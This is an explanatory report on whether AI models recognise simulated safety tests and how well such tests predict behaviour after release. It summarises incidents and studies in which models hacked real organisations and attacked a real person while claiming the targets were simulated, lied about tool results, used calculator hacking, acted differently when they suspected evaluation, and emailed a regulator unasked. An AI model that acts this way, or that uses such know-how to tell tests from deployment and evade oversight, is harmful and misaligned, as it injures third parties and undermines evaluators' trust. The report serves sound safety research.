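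Reusing the design rather than the agent itself avoids releasing an agent that would discover its creators had lied to it all its life and had ended the worlds of others like it. Nobody knows how such an agent would react. But the agents left inside may be wronged by the test if they are enough like people to make it informative. Cannell suggests sparing them pain where possible and storing those of moral worth so that somebody can revive them later. He estimated in 2022 that storing ten terabytes would cost about $100 a year.

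### Soares's argument from the size of reality

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has argued that a very intelligent AI would recognise the real world when it reached it. He was criticising a different plan from Cannell's. Its supporters hope to keep an AI well behaved after its release by making it unsure whether it is still in training. They would move it through a series of increasingly large simulations, so that the real world might look like just another one.

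The plan relies on a simple calculation. Let p be the probability the AI gives to still being in a test. If it betrays its operators in the real world, it gains G by its own standards, and if it does so in a test, it loses L. Betrayal has a positive expected value when

(1 − p)G > pL,

which means when p is below G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, the AI must think a test at least as likely as not for the plan to work. If the gain is 99 times the loss, it must be at least 99% sure that it is in a test. The plan also assumes that the AI cares about the penalty at all, which Soares doubts.

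Soares argues that p would be very low in the real world, however many simulations came before. Reality would be the first very large world the AI had seen. It would contain far more computing power than the AI itself, and a plausible explanation of how the AI and its operators came to exist. A world like the building game Minecraft has neither. Its landscape could not have produced an AI company, and the English words on its signs have no history within the game.

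Soares adds that the real world contains a vast number of human minds. When somebody makes a clever trade on a stock market, people all over the world may respond intelligently, and a simulator would have to supply their thinking too. Producing a billion stupid trades would be easy by comparison. He also suggests that the laws of physics are simpler than the rules of an invented world, with their arbitrary details. He is less sure of this point and admits it may rest on confused metaphysics.

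A developer could run the AI on a thousandth of the host computer and give the rest to ordinary virtual machines. The test world could then contain nearly a thousand times as much computing power as the AI uses. So reality need not be the first place where the AI encounters more computing power than it uses, although it would still be the first with anything like the world's supply.

Soares concedes that deceiving such an AI is possible in principle. The developers could alter its thoughts directly so that it believed a small world was large. But they would have to do this for every relevant thought and keep doing it as the AI became more capable and learned to think in new ways. He considers this prohibitively difficult. He also suspects that anyone who understood an AI's mind well enough to do it could instead build a safe AI that didn't need to be deceived.

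He and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeat the argument in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they have heard the plan from senior people at AI companies more often than they like. They make the argument more confidently here, predicting that the AI will recognise the real world "with great confidence". They also write that an AI might take seriously the idea that our whole universe is a simulation, but would have no particular reason to think that the simulators cared how it treated people. In the calculation, p might then be high, but L would no longer be a penalty for harming humans.

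### What carries over to testing before release

Soares's opponents want an AI in the real world to think it may be in a test, but a developer testing an AI before release wants it to think it may be in the real world. Soares's reasons still apply in the developer's case, but only to an AI that knows what the real world should be like. If the real world reliably shows certain signs that small worlds lack, an AI that knows this can conclude from their absence that it is in a small world.

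Cannell's agents have seen only one world, and nobody has told them how many computers it ought to have. McCluskey similarly calls Soares's concerns far-fetched in this setting. He writes that people can't tell a real stock market from a fake one unless they have experience of real ones, and that an AI in a simbox would not have the computing power to do much better. Magic could give the AI a coherent explanation of its origin. Humans lived for most of their history without a good account of their own origins and did not conclude that they were in a simulation.

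The argument applies much better to the language models that developers actually test. They have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they know roughly how large the world is, what it contains and how companies make AI. Such a model would probably recognise a kingdom of wizards as a story or a game. It might still play its part, and even give up its life to save the others, but the testers would not know whether this showed its own preferences or its idea of how the story should end. Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested even when the test looks like ordinary office work.

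Cannell's proposal therefore suits a kind of AI that developers are not building. He wrote in 2022 that existing language models were unlikely to develop into human-level AI, and expected brain-like agents that learned from their own experience. To test a language model this way, developers would first have to train one without the modern writing that makes such models useful. They could then create a convincing world for it, but the tested model would be very different from the one they meant to release.

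## Do today's models notice that a test is simulated, and does it change what they do?

A language model would recognise a kingdom of wizards as fiction, but most safety tests look more like ordinary work, and it is harder to say whether models see through them. Researchers ask four separate questions:

1. Can a model tell a test from real use when somebody asks?
2. Does it mention that it may be in a test when nobody asks?
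3. Does it think the test is about its conduct, and not only its skill?
4. Does any of this change what it does?

A model can recognise that it is in a test without recognising what the testers are looking for. In a hacking exercise, for instance, a model knows from its instructions that it is in a test, but it may not realise that the testers mainly want to see whether it attacks anyone outside the exercise.

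A model can also have evaluation awareness without simulation awareness, or the reverse, and the two can distort a result in opposite directions. A model may behave better than it would in deployment if it thinks somebody is judging its conduct, and worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary.

### What each measure misses

The simplest way to test whether models notice a test is to ask them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, while people scored 0.92.

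As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out, asking a model afterwards whether a prompt was a test doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. If a manager asks an employee whether yesterday's odd email was a security drill, the employee may say yes without having suspected anything at the time. The answers also mean little without a comparison with real use. In OpenAI's comparison, 98.9–100% of conventional test runs were classified as tests, against 5.38% of production conversations.

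To find out what a model notices by itself, researchers have a second language model search its answers, and any reasoning it wrote before answering, for mentions of a test. Developers often show outsiders only a summary of this reasoning, or none of it. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found more signs of evaluation awareness in the full reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 than in the summaries. The search can also fail on a new model. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that their tools sometimes missed the model's remarks about simulation because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models.

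A model may also recognise a test and write nothing about it. Researchers can study this with a model organism, which is a model trained to have a particular trait. One such model labels the types of data in its computer code when it thinks it is in a test, but not in deployment. The newer one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also signals recognition outside programming, and its training discourages it from mentioning tests in its reasoning. Researchers can use these signals to tell, for each prompt, whether the model recognised a test, and then check whether another measure detects the recognition it doesn't put into words. But an ordinary model may not keep quiet about tests in the same way as one trained to do so.

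Researchers search a model's reasoning for signs that it thinks the test is about its conduct, or ask it afterwards what the exercise was for. Both methods have the same problems. Researchers can only learn whether the suspicion affects behaviour by comparing runs where the model suspects a test with runs where it doesn't.

### Clues in the task and clues in the environment

A model can suspect a test because of the task itself, or because of how the tools and people respond. In their April 2026 study of whether models would sabotage safety research, Souly and colleagues found a way to separate these clues. They took records of the UK AI Security Institute's own staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise the job in each record, and reran the jobs in their test software, where another model played the user and the tools. The jobs were the same, so if a model could tell the reruns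 from the originals, the clues probably came from the environment.

The team either showed a model two records side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test, or loaded one record into the model's memory as if it had just happened and asked whether it was a test. In the side-by-side comparison of ordinary jobs, most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The team's changes to Petri, the open-source program they started from, also made its sabotage scenarios look less like tests. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared scenarios from the two versions, it picked the original as more like a test 74% of the time.

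All the models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from the staff's real use. Their explanations often mentioned the high stakes and the sensitive situation, which the ordinary programming jobs lacked. Those differences would remain even if the imitation tools were more realistic.

Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if it meets the same mix of tasks in deployment, because those tasks would make it equally suspicious there. This holds if the tasks are the model's only clue, but Soares argues that the real world also contains signs a test can't imitate. If deployment contains such signs, a model could suspect a test in both settings at first, then rule it out only in deployment.

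The study also found that two measures of whether a model notices a test ranked the models in opposite orders. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 17.1% when it reasoned, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But when the researchers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at recognising tests. Unprompted mentions alone would have made the newer model seem easier to fool.

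The rate at which models mention that they might be in a test depends on which attempts researchers count. The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again, and it sometimes did so because the tested model had become suspicious. Counting only the final attempt therefore gives a lower rate than averaging over all of them. A mention also may not show that the model believes it is being tested, since models often raised the possibility and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

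Opus 4.5 became more suspicious when the research threatened to alter the model itself, but this threat made no overall difference to how often models refused to help. This suggests that suspicion can rise without changing behaviour, though the threat may also have had another effect on refusals that offset the effect of suspicion. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model that sabotaged research only when it was sure it wouldn't be caught could have produced the same result.

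### Suspicion in a simulated kitchen

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) measured suspicion in a different test, where models control a robot. The benchmark has eleven household and laboratory tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a hazard in the scene. In one, a person asks the robot to clear a knife off a board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Each task comes in six versions, from a question in a chat to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in the chat version to 47% with the arm.

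In early versions of the benchmark, models often suspected a test when they met a hazard immediately, so Alt put one or two harmless tasks before the hazard. In the final version, on hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, the models' reasoning showed suspicion in 19% of episodes that called for a single answer and 6% of those where the model acted step by step and saw the results. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The two OpenAI models seldom showed any reasoning, and the summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning contained no sign of suspicion. Models rarely mentioned that the environment was simulated, although the camera images were not photorealistic.

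Each of the three models that anyone can download acted unsafely less often in episodes where it showed signs of suspicion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes with such signs and 39% of those without. Alt warns that if this holds generally, simulated tests will underestimate how often robots act unsafely in deployment, but adds that awareness doesn't appear to influence outcomes systematically. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was about to mix bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. It reasoned that this was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but decided that it was probably expected to mix the liquids, and did so.

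The gap between 24% and 39% doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because an obvious hazard could both look like a test and be easier to refuse.

Mixing different versions of a task can also create a gap in safety between suspicious and unsuspicious episodes. Models were both more suspicious and safer when they gave a single answer, with unsafe actions in 21% of episodes compared with 43% when they acted step by step. If 2,000 single-answer episodes and 1,000 step-by-step ones followed these rates, and suspicion changed nothing, about 106 of the 440 suspicious episodes would be unsafe (24%), compared with about 744 of the other 2,560 (29%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash varied much more between versions, from 2% unsafe in chat to 80% with the arm, so mixing its results could produce a wider gap. Comparing episodes of the same task in the same version would remove this problem, but obvious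 hazards could still distort the comparison if some versions of a scene were easier to read than others.

### Changing the belief and keeping the task

Researchers can avoid these problems by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* does this with a task whose prompt includes a note about a donation and on which models give biased answers. The researchers began every prompt with a sentence telling the model it was part of an evaluation designed to test its behaviour. The models then mentioned testing more often, and their bias fell greatly. Nothing else in the prompts changed, so the added sentence must have caused the difference.

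The researchers conclude that hidden awareness of the test probably wasn't causing the bias, because a model that already knew about the test wouldn't have reacted to the sentence. But a model with a slight suspicion might react to having it confirmed. The sentence may also have worked as a warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model's own suspicion would change its answers.

Another method, called steering, changes the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. Researchers used it on the model organism that labels its code in tests. When they steered the model towards treating the situation as deployment, it showed less of its test behaviour. Steering can therefore suppress a model's reaction to tests, though in this case the researchers had trained that reaction into the model.

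The most detailed experiments of this kind came after a series of accidents in which models mistook real systems for parts of a simulation.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, models working on hacking exercises had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises.

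The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its harmful software on the real internet would be wrong. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Fifteen real systems ran the software before the public library that hosted it took it down.
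- An unreleased research model treated real systems as part of the exercise for most of its run, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information, and hacking exercises often contain realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a mistake. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped.

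In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew much of this account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

### Would the models have stopped if they had known?

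Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence it had seen. It showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then restarted the models from chosen points in the original records and changed the evidence they received or the first words of their reasoning. When a test ran for several steps, another model simulated the tools' responses.

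| Model | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but still acted outside its sandbox in about 45%, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating plainly that the system was live on the public internet | It never continued by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
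| Research model, shortly before it stopped | None | It backed off within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model, at the same point | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | It never backed off |
| Research model, at the same point | Reasoning that began with a neutral statement | It backed off in 14% of reruns |
| Research model, at the same point | Reasoning that began by saying the situation was real | It always backed off |
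| Research model, at the same point | Reasoning that began by saying the internet was simulated | It never backed off |

These experiments show that beliefs about reality can change what a model does. But admitting that the target might be real made little difference to Mythos 5's behavior, and it stopped only after an unmistakable statement that the target was real. The research model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, may have been luck, since the model seldom backed off within ten actions when Anthropic repeated the run unchanged. Anthropic is unsure whether it would have stopped later or continued indefinitely.

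The method has weaknesses. Each rerun began partway through the original run, with the model's earlier actions still in the record, and a model may continue whatever it has been doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. Starting the research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation is real may also act partly as an instruction to stop.

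The lack of a way to quit also seems to have mattered. The research model could no longer finish the exercise because its intended target had shut down. When Anthropic reran the exercise and told the model it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of discovering the shutdown.

Mythos 5 gave different answers about what it believed depending on how and when Anthropic asked. When asked normally, it admitted in 13% of cases that its actions might affect the real world. That rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Such admissions were also much more common near the point where it committed to its plan than later in the run.

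Anthropic looked for further evidence with a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The output of such tools is sometimes made up, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had unexpressed doubts about whether the environment was simulated.

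### Rebuilding the UK institute's incident

In July, during one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though the testers had invented them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the situation in simulation to find out whether the model attacked because it believed these people weren't real.

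When the record of a task grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary and continues from there. The researchers used this mechanism to produce a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the person was real and outside the exercise, while others removed details that the model had treated as signs of a simulation. The researchers then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

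With about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually described the attack as harmful and against the rules. But when it simply continued with the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models behaved similarly. The researchers ran the reconstruction 225 times on each of ten models, and in 42% of all runs the model continued the attack or prepared to. Several models did this in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that a real person would be harmed. The size of this mismatch between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the question was only whether the person was real, the researchers found clear evidence of a mismatch in just three models. This is a problem for measuring awareness by asking models, because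 their answers may not reflect what guides their actions.

When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the person was real, the answers often contained poor arguments. The researchers listed 15 kinds, all supporting the conclusion that the person was simulated. In 17% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the person must be part of the exercise. This argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. In 12%, it cited the year 2026, as it had in Anthropic's incident.

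Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the person simulated as the attack went on, and new evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. The researchers had another model review what Mythos 5 had seen in 25 runs. It found that the evidence pointed away from any link between the person and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one. The researchers call this pattern motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish a task, but they had little information about the training.

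Mythos 5 was wrong when it said in July that the person was simulated, but any model that says so in the reconstruction is right, however carefully the reconstruction is built. The researchers think this had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5. In the runs they checked, it rarely considered whether its tool results were simulated (9% of runs). They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it raised the possibility too often.

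### When a model says that everything is fake

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried.

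In more than half of their runs, most of the models considered whether the online services they were using were simulated. They often called the services real at one point and simulated at another, but every model except GPT-6 Astra said "real" in more runs than "simulated". Fewer models claimed that somebody was making up the results of their commands. GPT-6 Astra said so in 89% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and each of the others in less than 10%.

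The claim was correct, because another language model was writing every result. In their earlier tests of GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues had tried to make the simulation harder to detect. They gave the simulating model a tool for computing hashes, which it had been getting wrong, and told it to rewrite a response whenever the tested model noticed a mistake. GPT-6 Astra still found real errors, but also reported some that didn't exist. It rejected one hash as fake, saying it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the researchers counted 64.

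GPT-6 Astra sometimes cited the simulation as a reason why its attack was acceptable, but it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. The researchers can't tell whether believing it was in a simulation caused the model to attack or only gave it an excuse. They also reran ten scenarios that had often led to attacks, adding a sentence that said anything not listed as within the rules was outside them. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The environment was just as artificial as before, so the belief that nothing was real can't be the whole explanation.

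Evaluation awareness is the main difficulty with Anthropic's newer models. Mythos 5 suspected a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, though it identified that purpose 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The later models attacked much less and were much more likely to suspect such a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognizing the test more often.

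When Anthropic recreated its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have held back if the targets had been real, so the 30% could be too high. The UK institute's test could have the opposite problem of rates that are too low, because newer models may have held back when they suspected that somebody was judging them.

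Models sometimes say that their surroundings are fake in real use as well as in tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that simulation awareness appeared in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 said the same thing in July while attacking a real person.

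## How well do simulated tests predict behaviour after release?

The most direct check on a simulated test is to write down its predictions, release the model and count what the model does in real use. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and made similar comparisons in retrospect for earlier models in the GPT-5 series. They replay randomly chosen recent ChatGPT conversations, as described earlier, and the new model writes one reply in each. Simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments. The rest of the method has three steps:

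1. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
2. A language model with fixed instructions, called a grader, marks each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of marked replies is the forecast.
3. After release, the same grader marks replies from real use, and the team compares the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded conversations from business customers, third-party software built on the models and OpenAI's programming agent Codex, as well as any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore mostly describe ordinary chat, which is much easier to replay than an agent's work.

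The team forecast 20 categories of behaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real rates. These final forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

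### Right direction, rough size

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with an older one, which tests a new model on difficult messages that made earlier models misbehave. The older method covers only nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 cases over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of those cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the older method in seven (54%).

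Three of the older method's six misses were in one category, support for extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change each time. Without that category, the simulation got nine out of ten right and the older method got seven, a much smaller advantage. Across all categories, including those the older method doesn't cover, the simulation got 84% of these larger changes right.

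The sizes of the forecasts were rougher. They were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
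| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first row is the method's best success. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that.

Over all 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But even a crude forecast gets a high correlation, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

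The team's own statistical test gave a similar result. The team had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but overall it did not. The simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, though its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less.

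A developer would therefore like to use the simulation to predict behaviours that are about to change and the old rate to predict the rest, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. A large predicted change is not a reliable guide. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of its old rate, but the rate tripled.

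### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that assumed no change in the rate would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

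A forecast like this can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the old model differ from their conversations with the new one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations. Call the original forecast F, the rate from this second simulation S and the real rate P. Then

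F/P = (F/S) × (S/P).

F and S come from the same simulation with different conversations, so F/S measures the effect of using old conversations. S and P come from the same kind of conversations, so S/P measures the effect of the simulated environment. The two effects can cancel out, making the forecast right by accident. This would happen if a faulty environment halved the rate and the old conversations doubled it.

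The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers think the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this, but only forecasts for later models can show how much the fix helps.

The forecast was off by a factor of 21 even though the test used real conversations, including their spelling mistakes. The users were the easier part of the simulation to get right, at least for a single reply.

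The audit for new misbehaviour did better on calculator hacking. It found the behaviour when the team ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance. This is a single success, and the behaviour was fairly common. The audit of real use found nothing new for GPT-5.4. The team estimates that it would have detected any new type of misbehaviour occurring in more than about three in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times in the sample.

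Misbehaviour rates also change after release. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions. Even a perfect forecast for launch day could be out of date a month later. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Does the replay look like a test?

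Replayed conversations look much more like real use than conventional tests do on the measures of evaluation awareness described in the previous section. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise the conventional tests mainly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

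Without prompting, GPT-5.2 reasoned that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2–26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests and 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it in 62–76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. In the replays, the rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the real-use rates.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, a new model continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that they are not in its own style. A forecast can also be inaccurate when the model has little awareness of being tested, because a faulty environment can change the model's behaviour without making it suspect a test. The calculator-hacking forecast failed because its environment was wrong.

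### OpenAI as its own examiner

Williams and colleagues work for OpenAI and assessed its models using its own graders and private conversations that outsiders can't check. They disclosed that, after seeing the results, they found two mistakes in their baselines. Correcting these mistakes weakened the evidence that the simulation beat the older method, raising p from 0.006 to 0.047, where p is the probability of an advantage at least that large if neither method were better. They no longer treat that result as confirmed.

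The forecasts also depend on the graders' accuracy. If a grader misses the same lies in the simulation and in real use, the two measured rates will match, but both will be too low. The graders rely heavily on the model's written reasoning to detect dishonest behaviour, and the researchers warn that future models might reason less openly or learn to hide what they intend. They also warn that old conversations are a poor guide to how people will use a model with new abilities or new tools.

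An outsider can run a weaker version of the test with public data. The team tried this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The method is useful for a regulator with no other data, but nobody has shown that it works for agents.

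### Simulating an agent's tools

Testers who replay an agent's work may have to supply hundreds of tool results for a single task. Williams and colleagues tested whether a language model could supply realistic results, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff worked with Codex. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- It could read the original session. If the new agent gave the same command as the old one, it could return the same result, including any failure.
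- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands there that didn't need a network.
- It could search a database of past commands and their results from other sessions, to see what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- It had read-only access to network services, so it could look up what a request would probably have returned.

To measure realism, the team gave another language model the start of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. This judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

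For many commands, the copy of the code means the simulator does not have to make up the output. The researchers say the original session, like any recording, helps less when the new model takes very different actions from the old one.

The 49.5% figure comes from one judge, GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools. The team spent eight rounds improving the instructions for each role. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of world-model safety that the value of a simulated test depends partly on whether the simulator is independent enough of the system under test. The same concern applies to the judge. If GPT-5.4 simulates a program's response incorrectly, it may also miss the error as judge, while a newer model might detect it.

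Realistic sessions do not guarantee accurate forecasts. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own work with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in real sessions. This is encouraging, but the team checked it for a model it already had. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the team published forecasts without real rates to compare them with.

### Paying for realism

OpenAI could start from real sessions, but outside testers often have to invent the whole situation, with a language model playing both the user and the tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tests were made more realistic by spending more computation on each step. The work started from Petri, which the UK AI Security Institute also used.

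In the first technique, critique refinement, the simulator drafts four versions of its next move, such as a user's message or the output of a command. A copy of the model under test explains what makes each draft look like a test. The simulator rewrites each draft, and the copy chooses the more realistic of the old and new versions. After two rounds, the four remaining drafts go through a knockout, and the model under test sees only the winner.

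The second technique, for programming agents, is closer to real use than the UK institute's imitation of Claude Code. The tested model runs inside the real product, so the instructions and tool descriptions are genuine and only the tools' responses are simulated.

To score realism, the researchers showed the tested model a simulated conversation and a real one and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model chose the simulated conversation, before and after critique refinement, and the relative cost of each test.

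| Tested model | Win rate before | Win rate after | Cost compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 23 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 18 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 29 times |

For Sonnet 4.6, the cost rose from $0.93 to about $19 a test. The real software raised the win rate in programming tests from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two techniques worked better than using either alone in these tests.

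All these figures are far below the 49.5% that OpenAI reported, but the tasks were different. OpenAI's judge compared two endings to the same real session. In the newer study, the model compared an entire invented conversation with a real one, often about something else. Ahlqvist and colleagues removed part of that difference by starting their tests with the first message of real programming sessions. The win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20% with either technique, because the model could still recognise the test from its invented tools and users.

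More realistic tests also changed what the models did, though not always in the same direction. Much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour in the original tests was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It did this when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and nobody else to turn to. The realistic tests never produced that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the organisation instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic tests. It tended to refuse when the harm was stated openly but went along when the harm was a small part of routine work. A developer who used only the original tests might have overestimated the risk from GPT-5.5 and underestimated the risk from Sonnet 4.6.

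Part of the change may have come from tests drifting off their intended subject, since leaving out the dangerous part is the easiest way to make a conversation look ordinary. The drift was largest for GPT-5.5, whose score for staying on the subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. But the gains in realism remained when the researchers looked only at tests that stayed on the subject.

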